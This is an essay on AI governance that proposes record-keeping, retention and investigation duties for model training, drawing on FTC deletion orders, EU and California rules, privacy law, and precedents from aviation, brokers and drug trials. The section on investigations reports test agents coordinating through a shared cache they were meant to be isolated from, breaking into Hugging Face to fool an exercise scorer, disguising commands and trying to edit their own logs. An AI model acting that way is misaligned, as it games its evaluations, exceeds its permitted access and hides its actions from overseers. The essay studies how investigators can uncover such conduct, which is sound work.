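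The agency's power over unfair and deceptive practices is well suited to questions about a company's decisions. If a company told customers that its safeguards worked while its own tests showed otherwise, the evidence would be the test results and messages, which companies usually have. The agency is in a weaker position if it wants to know why a model misbehaved, because a company's written explanation can only be as good as its records from training.

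To comply with some of the agency's earlier orders, companies would need to know much more about their models' origins. In 2021 the agency settled a case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. It alleged that Everalbum had misled customers about its use of face recognition, had used their photos to develop the technology, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos, the face data it had extracted without proper consent, and any models or algorithms it had developed with them. The company also had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement.

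The agency had imposed a similar order on the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica in 2019. It obtained another in 2022 against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over children's data from a diet app, and more in 2023 against the education platform Edmodo, the doorbell-camera company Ring and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. Most of these orders were settlements, so courts have hardly tested the remedy's limits.

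A company can obey such an order only if it can trace the data forward to every model that used it. Suppose the warfarin chatbot's developer had trained on 40,000 conversations taken from a health app without permission, and had to delete every model developed with them. The engineers would have to work through cases like these:

- Model A trained on the conversations.
- Model B started from one of A's checkpoints.
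- Model C trained on text that A had written.
- Model D learned from rewards that A had assigned.

An order covering models developed "in whole or in part" with the data plainly applies to A, and almost certainly to B. Lawyers could argue for a long time about C and D, but only if someone recorded which models were built from which others, which wrote the training text and which graded the answers. Without those records, the company must either delete every model that might be affected or make a sworn statement it can't support.

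Good records also make the order cheaper to obey. If the conversations entered only in post-training, and the developer still has the checkpoint from just before, it can delete the later versions and repeat only that stage. If it kept no earlier checkpoint, it may have to repeat the whole $50 million run. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to track their data, even if they have no wish to help an investigator. The reason is weak, though, because few companies expect such an order, and the orders bind only the companies named in them.

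### The duties against the four questions

| Duty | Membership | Processing | Cause | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation | Types and origins of data | General account of filtering | Nothing specific | Reasons for key design choices |
| EU public summary | Large public datasets, top 10% of crawled domains | Opt-outs and removal of illegal content | Nothing | Nothing |
| EU safety code | Nothing | Nothing | Root-cause analysis after a serious incident | Evaluation results and safety measures |
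| EU high-risk rules (from December 2027) | Description of datasets | General account of data preparation | Logs of operation, not training | Reasons for design choices |
| California AB 2013 | Broad description of sources | Whether the developer cleaned or modified the data | Nothing | Nothing |
| California SB 53 | Nothing | Nothing | Brief description of an incident | Risk plan and summaries of assessments |
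| FTC deletion orders | Which models used the unlawful data | In effect, which models descend from others | Nothing | Nothing |

The decision column has the most useful entries because regulators are used to asking companies for reasons and test results. Most rows have an entry in the membership column, but only a deletion order depends on linking particular data to particular models. The injured man could not use any of these duties to find out whether the developer had trained on the thread.

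The cause column is close to empty. To test whether the reassurance reward caused the advice, an expert would need the reward model, the answers it scored, the training settings and the checkpoint from before that stage of training. No law in the table requires a developer to keep any of these, the random seeds or the order in which the run used its data. Annex XI lists minimum contents, so a regulator could argue that a proper account of training should include more. But the Act requires a description, and a developer can describe a reward without saving the program that calculated it.

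Other rules put some indirect pressure on developers to keep records. Developers must preserve evidence once they can foresee a lawsuit, and the EU's new product liability rules may lead a court to presume that a product was defective if its maker fails to disclose evidence. A cautious company might therefore keep its checkpoints, but another might conclude that evidence it lawfully deleted long before any claim can't be held against it.

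### Where privacy law pulls the other way

Some of the records an investigator would want contain personal data, and privacy law limits how long a company may keep them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company keep data that identifies people only for as long as its purpose for using the data requires. People can often ask for their data to be erased. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has punished companies for keeping too much data. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle allegations that included keeping children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely.

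The AI Act creates the same conflict on a smaller scale. It lets developers use sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias, but they must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. The July amendments widened this permission, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). If someone later suspects that the correction caused a harmful behaviour, the developer will have been legally required to delete part of the evidence.

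Still, a company shouldn't be able to use privacy as an excuse for keeping no records. Code, settings, random seeds, test scores and the identifiers in a data-order log contain little or no personal data. Approval notes name employees, but that is rarely a serious obstacle. Privacy is a bigger obstacle for training text, which includes many people's names and posts, and for user conversations used in post-training. It is less clear whether checkpoints contain personal data, because a model can memorise personal details, and European regulators don't accept that a model is automatically anonymous.

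For some of this material, the developer could delete the text and keep a hash of it. If the man's lawyers have their own copy of the forum thread, they could hash it and look for a match. This would answer the membership question only for an exact copy, because changing one character changes the hash. An engineer also couldn't use a hash to read the answers that the reward favoured. Hashing doesn't always protect privacy either, because someone can guess a short message, hash the guess and see whether it matches. Mixing a secret key into each hash makes that much harder, as long as the company stores the key separately.

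Erasure requests also affect how a developer should hash its records. Suppose a user asks the developer to delete a conversation from a training batch. If the developer hashed the batch as a single file, it can't prove that the rest of the batch is genuine after the deletion. If it hashed each conversation separately, it can delete one, keep its hash and still prove that the others are genuine. Either way, the deletion makes an exact rerun of that training step impossible, but an approximate rerun would lack only one example.

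The GDPR allows a company to refuse to erase data that it needs for a legal claim or that the law requires it to process. The first exception is a poor basis for keeping every conversation in case somebody sues one day. The second would be much firmer, but it depends on a law that names the records, and no such law currently covers reward-training conversations that a developer wants to keep for a future safety investigation.

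## Which further record-keeping duties would make safety investigations possible?

After a serious incident, an investigator needs the exact version of the model and the system prompt and safeguards in place at the time. To explain the model's behaviour, the investigator also needs records of the data, rewards and earlier models that went into it. Test results and messages from before release would show what the company already knew. These records are of little use unless the investigator can be confident that nobody has altered them.

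Current statutes mostly require written descriptions of these things. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI voluntarily gave outsiders much more than that, and they still could not determine the cause.

### An investigation that stopped short of the cause

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face. OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, drew on six days at OpenAI's offices, about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged through a shared software cache. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the cache as a message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem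 mainly to have wanted to learn how the exercises' automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

That account details what happened, but to explain why the models were willing to do it, the researchers would have had to examine the models' training, which was largely out of scope. OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July and excluded earlier incidents during training. One researcher mentioned that the agents' training had taught them to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took assignments from each other, but Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to check. OpenAI also redacted some context about how it had trained and used the research model behind about 95% of the agents.

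The evidence had gaps too. The transcripts didn't give times for individual actions, so the researchers had to reconstruct the times. Most transcripts were missing a little activity, and more than 7% contained commands that the agents had deliberately disguised as other commands. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights on a cluster running the cache software. The researchers thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but could not rule it out.

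Preservation rules assume that people might destroy evidence. In this case, many of the programs under investigation were trying to edit their own logs. METR argued in October 2026 that companies should treat the tools for observing AI systems as security-critical infrastructure, because the systems may start covering up their misbehaviour.

A company can also discover an incident long after it happened. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the break-in that the company's first scan missed happened in January 2026, and the company didn't find it until that August, while assembling transcripts for METR. If Anthropic had kept transcripts for only six months, the minimum the EU will require for high-risk systems, it could have deleted the evidence before finding the break-in.

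### What METR could conclude about Anthropic

METR's two rounds of reviews of Anthropic in October and November 2026 show how much an outside review depends on what the reviewer is allowed to see and publish, although these reviews weren't incident investigations.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but they considered the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence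 suggested. They could judge the company's reasoning, but without the underlying records they could not tell what was missing from the internal report.

METR had much better access in November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work, about fifteen staff interviews and internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

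METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to withhold, but readers could check only part of the argument. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate from benchmarks alone ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, depending on the analysis, so readers have to trust METR's reasons for settling on two. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. If a company can change the scope of an investigation halfway through, the investigator can't promise the public a complete answer.

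The access was still valuable. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called a speed-up of more than a factor of two "plausible". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reader of the public version would have had much less reason to suspect that they had crossed it.

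Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that outsiders can tell competent evaluators from overly friendly ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the assessment at all, and suggests that Congress should see the full version. I would put more weight on who decides what is redacted. The company can reasonably ask for a redaction, but it shouldn't make the final decision on evidence about its own conduct.

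### What researchers have proposed

METR's July 2026 proposal would have companies log every incident and open the worst ones to independent investigation. According to The Decoder, the investigators would ask whether particular reward-training runs had reinforced the behaviour involved and whether the company's planned fix would address the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

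*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that developers keep training documentation and share it with investigators on request. Developers would also keep a change log for each new model version, covering the data, feedback and learning methods behind the update. For severe incidents, the paper suggests secure programmes that give investigators access to the system itself. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) proposes also recording changes to safety layers and tools, and approvals for deployment. It recommends that unauthorised changes to the logs be detectable, and that a second log record who has viewed them.

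*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) points out that the EU AI Act implies a need to prove which version of a model was running but doesn't define how to do so. The paper also proposes an order of volatility, the forensic practice of first collecting the evidence that will disappear soonest. That would have helped at OpenAI, where evidence of some activity was lost when the agents' temporary computing environments reset.

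Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for giving outside evaluators a place within companies and the same access as employees, because tests on a finished model could not have caught an incident that arose earlier in development. An embedded evaluator could also notice a missing log in time for someone to fix it. But evaluators leave and forget, so companies would still need to keep the log.

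Other industries have already had to decide how long to keep such records, who holds them and what a court may do with them.

### Aviation

An airliner's flight data recorder stores at least the last 25 hours of measurements such as speed, altitude and control positions. Regulators specify the measurements in advance, so the airline can't choose favorable ones after a crash. In the United States, the operator must preserve the wreckage, recorders and relevant records until the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) takes custody of them. The manufacturer's engineers can join the investigation because they know the aircraft best, but the board keeps out lawyers and insurers.

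Under the international rules, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. US law applies this by barring the board's accident report from evidence in a civil suit for damages. The underlying facts remain usable, so an injured passenger can rely on the recorded altitude but has to hire an expert to interpret it.

This separation is the feature most worth copying. If an engineer explains a mistake to safety investigators, the investigators' conclusions are less likely to be read to a jury, but the injured person still has the evidence.

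The flight recorder is a less useful model. Much of what explains a crash usually happens in the final hours, while a chatbot's dangerous advice may come from a reward someone chose during training a year earlier. A flight recorder is closer to the chatbot's conversation log, and the equivalent of a training record is the aircraft's manufacturing records.

In January 2024, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 shortly after take-off. Investigators found that the aircraft had left the factory without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. Workers had opened the panel for a repair, but Boeing could find no record of its removal. The cockpit voice recorder had also overwritten its two-hour recording. Investigators could still identify the failure because they had the aircraft, other repair records and a photograph showing the panel without its bolts. They would have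 a much harder job investigating an AI system if they had only the finished model and a witness from the company.

### Securities brokers

Under Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), US brokers must keep some business records for six years and many others, including business messages, for three. They must keep these records easily accessible for the first two years.

From 1997, the rule required electronic records to be kept in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase. Since 2023, brokers have been able to use an audit trail instead. It must record every change and deletion, including when it happened and who made it, and allow an examiner to recreate the original. Either an outside firm or a senior officer must also have independent access to the records and commit to giving them to regulators if the broker doesn't.

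All of this would work for the smaller training records, such as settings, approvals and test results. An audit trail suits a developer better than an unerasable disk, because an engineer can correct an entry or delete one person's data and the trail will record the change. Thousands of terabytes of checkpoints would be harder to keep this way, but the developer can store them normally and put their hashes in the protected system.

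The SEC also punishes missing records without having to prove that anyone lost money. In September 2022, 16 Wall Street firms agreed to pay more than $1.1 billion in penalties because staff had discussed business on personal phones and the firms hadn't kept the messages. A developer with a complete approval log could fail in the same way if its staff made the real decisions in private chats.

The rule is also easier to enforce because regulators know what a broker's records should contain, such as the buyer, price and time of each trade. Nobody has yet agreed on what a complete record of a change to a model's reward should contain, so a law on training records would have to define it.

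### Medicines

A company that tests a drug must keep a trial master file, which lets an inspector reconstruct how the trial ran and judge the quality of its data. It includes the protocol, every amendment, the approvals and the records of who did what. In the EU, the company must keep the file for at least 25 years after the trial ends, make any alteration traceable and name the people responsible for the archive.

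This duty comes closest to what a safety investigator would want, because it requires records that would let a stranger reconstruct the work. A developer could complete the EU's documentation form for AI models in full and still not meet that requirement.

In a drug trial, the doctors keep their own file, and the drug company must not have exclusive control of the data the doctors report. If the company changes a result, the doctors' copy won't match. In model training, one company usually collects the data, trains the model and writes the record, so a law would have to create a second custodian of the record.

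A drug trial also follows a protocol written beforehand, so an inspector can compare the plan with what happened. Engineers change a training run as they go, often for good reasons, and a rigid plan would be out of date within days. Logging each change as they make it would be enough. The larger difference is that a drug regulator can refuse to approve a medicine if the file is inadequate. AI developers generally don't need approval before release, so their regulator would need some other penalty.

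### A graded set of duties

A sensible law would require limited record-keeping for every large training run, and much more only after something has gone wrong. The terms below are a proposal based on these precedents. It matters more that the law sets specific numbers than exactly what they are.

| Duty | What it covers | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Dataset sources and versions, filter decisions, data order, code, settings, seeds, reward scores, test results, approvals with reasons, and parent models | Ten years after the developer retires the model |
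| Keep | Training text, reward-training answers, reward models and other graders, and checkpoints from every stage boundary and major change | While the model is in use, plus five years |
| Keep briefly | The other checkpoints | Three years |
| Freeze | All of the above for the model and its parents, plus conversation logs, system prompts and relevant staff messages | Until the investigator releases it |

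"Large" could mean 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the EU's existing threshold for systemic risk. The duty should cover any model above the threshold that the company lets act on real computer systems, and any smaller model that supplied one of these with training text or rewards. It should apply even if the developer doesn't plan to sell the model, because the main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research model that OpenAI never intended for production.

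The freeze needs a clear trigger because a chatbot with a billion users will generate a steady stream of complaints, many of them mistaken, whereas crashes are rare and obvious. After a single plausible report of serious injury, like the man's bleed, the company should freeze the conversation, the model version and the system prompt, and stop any scheduled deletion of that model's training records. A death, a cluster of similar injuries or an intrusion into someone else's computers should bring in the investigator and trigger a freeze of everything. The company should copy the evidence that would be lost soonest within hours, to storage that its AI agents can't reach.

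The developer would hold the bulky material. An independent depository would receive hashes at the end of each training stage and hold an encrypted copy of the logs, which are small.

Regulators could inspect the logs at any time, mainly to confirm that they exist and match the hashes. After a serious incident, an investigator with legal powers could examine everything, interview staff and order retraining experiments. Claimants would use discovery, as they do now. The public would get the investigator's report with as much of the evidence as possible.

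### Cost, secrecy and theft

The storage would be affordable. Suppose the developer of the $50 million model uses it for three years. By the earlier estimates, keeping everything except checkpoints in ordinary storage for eight years would cost about $200,000. Archiving 1,000 full checkpoints for three years would cost about the same, and keeping 100 of them for another five years would add $34,000. The total is under 0.9% of the training cost. Staff to maintain the archive would probably cost more than the storage.

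Checkpoints of mixture-of-experts models cost more to store relative to the cost of training. For these models, a law could require developers to keep the checkpoints from stage boundaries, plus only as many evenly spaced ones as they can store for 1% of the training budget.

Trade secrets are a real concern because a full training record comes close to showing how to build the model. Brinsa reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the METR redactions by arguing that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. But developers could be required to keep records without having to publish them. The dispute is over what investigators can disclose afterwards, and US aviation law has a workable answer. The NTSB can disclose a trade secret to protect health and safety. It normally gives the company notice and a chance to comment first, but the board makes the decision.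 Some evidence would still stay secret, so Cotra would have reason to be disappointed.

I find the risk of theft the hardest objection to storing checkpoints. Each one is another copy that a thief could take, and those from late in training are nearly as capable as the finished model. Checkpoints from before safety training may be more dangerous, because they have not yet learned to refuse harmful requests. A central archive of every company's checkpoints would be a major target for foreign intelligence agencies.

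The weights should stay with the developer, offline and encrypted, with the key split between the developer and the depository so that neither can open the archive alone. The investigator would work on the developer's premises. OpenAI already did some of this with the research model from the Hugging Face attack, which it says it deactivated, encrypted and closed to research access. These measures reduce the risk but don't remove it. If any extra copy of a model would be too dangerous, a regulator should be able to approve early deletion of its checkpoints, provided the developer keeps the data, code and seeds.

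### Privacy and candour

Keeping users' conversations for a long time is harder to justify than keeping settings that long. In clinical trials, the drug company receives patients' data under code numbers, and the doctors keep the list that connects the codes to names. A developer could similarly store reward-training conversations under codes and leave the list with a separate custodian. The codes wouldn't protect someone who typed their own name and diagnosis into the chat, so the developer would also have to remove obvious identifiers and log the removal. If a European law named these records and set an end date for keeping them, the company could also refuse requests to erase them early.

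Some engineers will also stop writing candidly if they expect strangers to read their notes. A person who would have written "this reward is making the model reckless" in a message may say it in person instead. A log that requires a reason for each change limits the damage, because a missing reason would be easy to spot. But the log can't ensure that the reasons are honest, and after a few years companies would probably learn to write bland ones.

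Pilots had a similar objection to cockpit recordings. US law therefore forbids the NTSB to release the audio and restricts litigants' access to it, although the NTSB publishes transcripts of the relevant parts. An AI law could give similar protection to interviews with investigators and to engineers' opinions about the cause of an incident. It shouldn't protect test results, reward scores or approvals from before the incident, or companies would shield awkward facts by including them in the protected material.

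Voluntary investigations also have a candour problem, because investigators depend on companies to invite them back. Wijk and colleagues disclosed that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again affected their judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Bot Mutiny notes that METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about losing access.

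### Why a company might rather delete

Keeping records can expose a developer to liability. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over books that the company had copied to train its models. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that both training on the books and scanning books the company had bought were fair use. He did not excuse the company's library of more than seven million pirated copies, which it had meant to keep permanently whether or not it trained on them. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books.

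The ruling doesn't penalise a company for keeping records of training. Anthropic's main fault was piracy, and it could lawfully keep the books it had bought and scanned. A cautious lawyer might still read the ruling as a reason to delete any dataset with a doubtful origin. The settlement also required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, subject to its duties to preserve evidence. That is a natural remedy for the authors, but investigators may then never be able to search the files for the source of a harmful behaviour. OpenAI's deletion of Books1 and Books2 created a similar problem.

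A rough calculation shows how strong the incentive can be. Suppose a developer sees a 5% chance of a $200 million lawsuit over a model. The claimant would win half the time with full records, but only one time in five without them, because the claimant has to prove the cause. Deleting the records then saves the developer, on average,

0.05 × (0.5 − 0.2) × $200 million = $3 million,

which is several times what storage would cost. Few companies would write this down, but a lawyer who recommends short retention periods is making a loose version of the same estimate.

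Good records can also clear a company, so a developer confident in its training has reason to keep them. The developers most tempted to delete their records are those that suspect the contents would make them look bad, and those are the cases an investigator most needs to see.

### Making it pay to keep records

If a developer can't produce the reward scores it had to keep, one remedy is for the court to presume that the reward contributed to the bad advice unless the developer proves otherwise. The law would have to create this presumption expressly. In 2001 a federal appeals court allowed a similar inference against a Connecticut school board that had destroyed hiring records it was legally required to keep. But for electronic evidence, Rule 37(e) now requires proof of intent before a court can draw such an inference. Under the rule's official notes, breaking a separate retention duty does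 not by itself show that a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve evidence for the lawsuit.

A presumption also has to be strong to deter the developers with the most damaging records. In the example, raising the claimant's chance of winning without records to 50% would cancel the average developer's gain from deleting them. But a developer whose records would give the claimant a 95% chance would still save $4.5 million by deleting them. Even if the injured man wins his case because of the presumption, nobody learns from it why the chatbot gave the advice.

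Fines for missing records deal with both problems better, especially if inspectors check the records before an incident. The fine has to be $60 million to cancel a $3 million gain if the gap is discovered only in the 5% of cases that end in a lawsuit, but $3 million is enough if an annual inspection always finds it. Inspection also catches accidental failures, such as a log that stopped recording in March, while there is still time to repair them.

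A safe harbour would reward good behaviour instead. In US aviation, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), unless the violation involved an accident or a crime. Similarly, a developer that kept complete records and promptly reported an incident could get lower regulatory fines or protection from punitive damages, but it should still have to compensate the people it injured.

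Limits on the use of evidence should be similarly restrained. Keeping the investigator's report out of civil suits seems worth the cost to the claimant, who would have to pay an expert to repeat some of the analysis. Keeping out the training record itself would be a mistake, because the man with the bleed can already request it in discovery and would lose that evidence in exchange for an investigation that might never happen.

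Copyright needs a separate rule. A legislature could provide that keeping a sealed copy of the training text, solely for investigation, is not a further infringement. The developer would still be liable for pirating a book, and the copyright owner could use the sealed copy to prove it. Publishers would reasonably insist that the rule cover only text that went into training, not a general library of the kind Alsup condemned. The rule would remove one reason not to keep the evidence, but a developer with a pirated dataset would still have a motive to get rid of it, so the rule would work only alongside inspections and fines.
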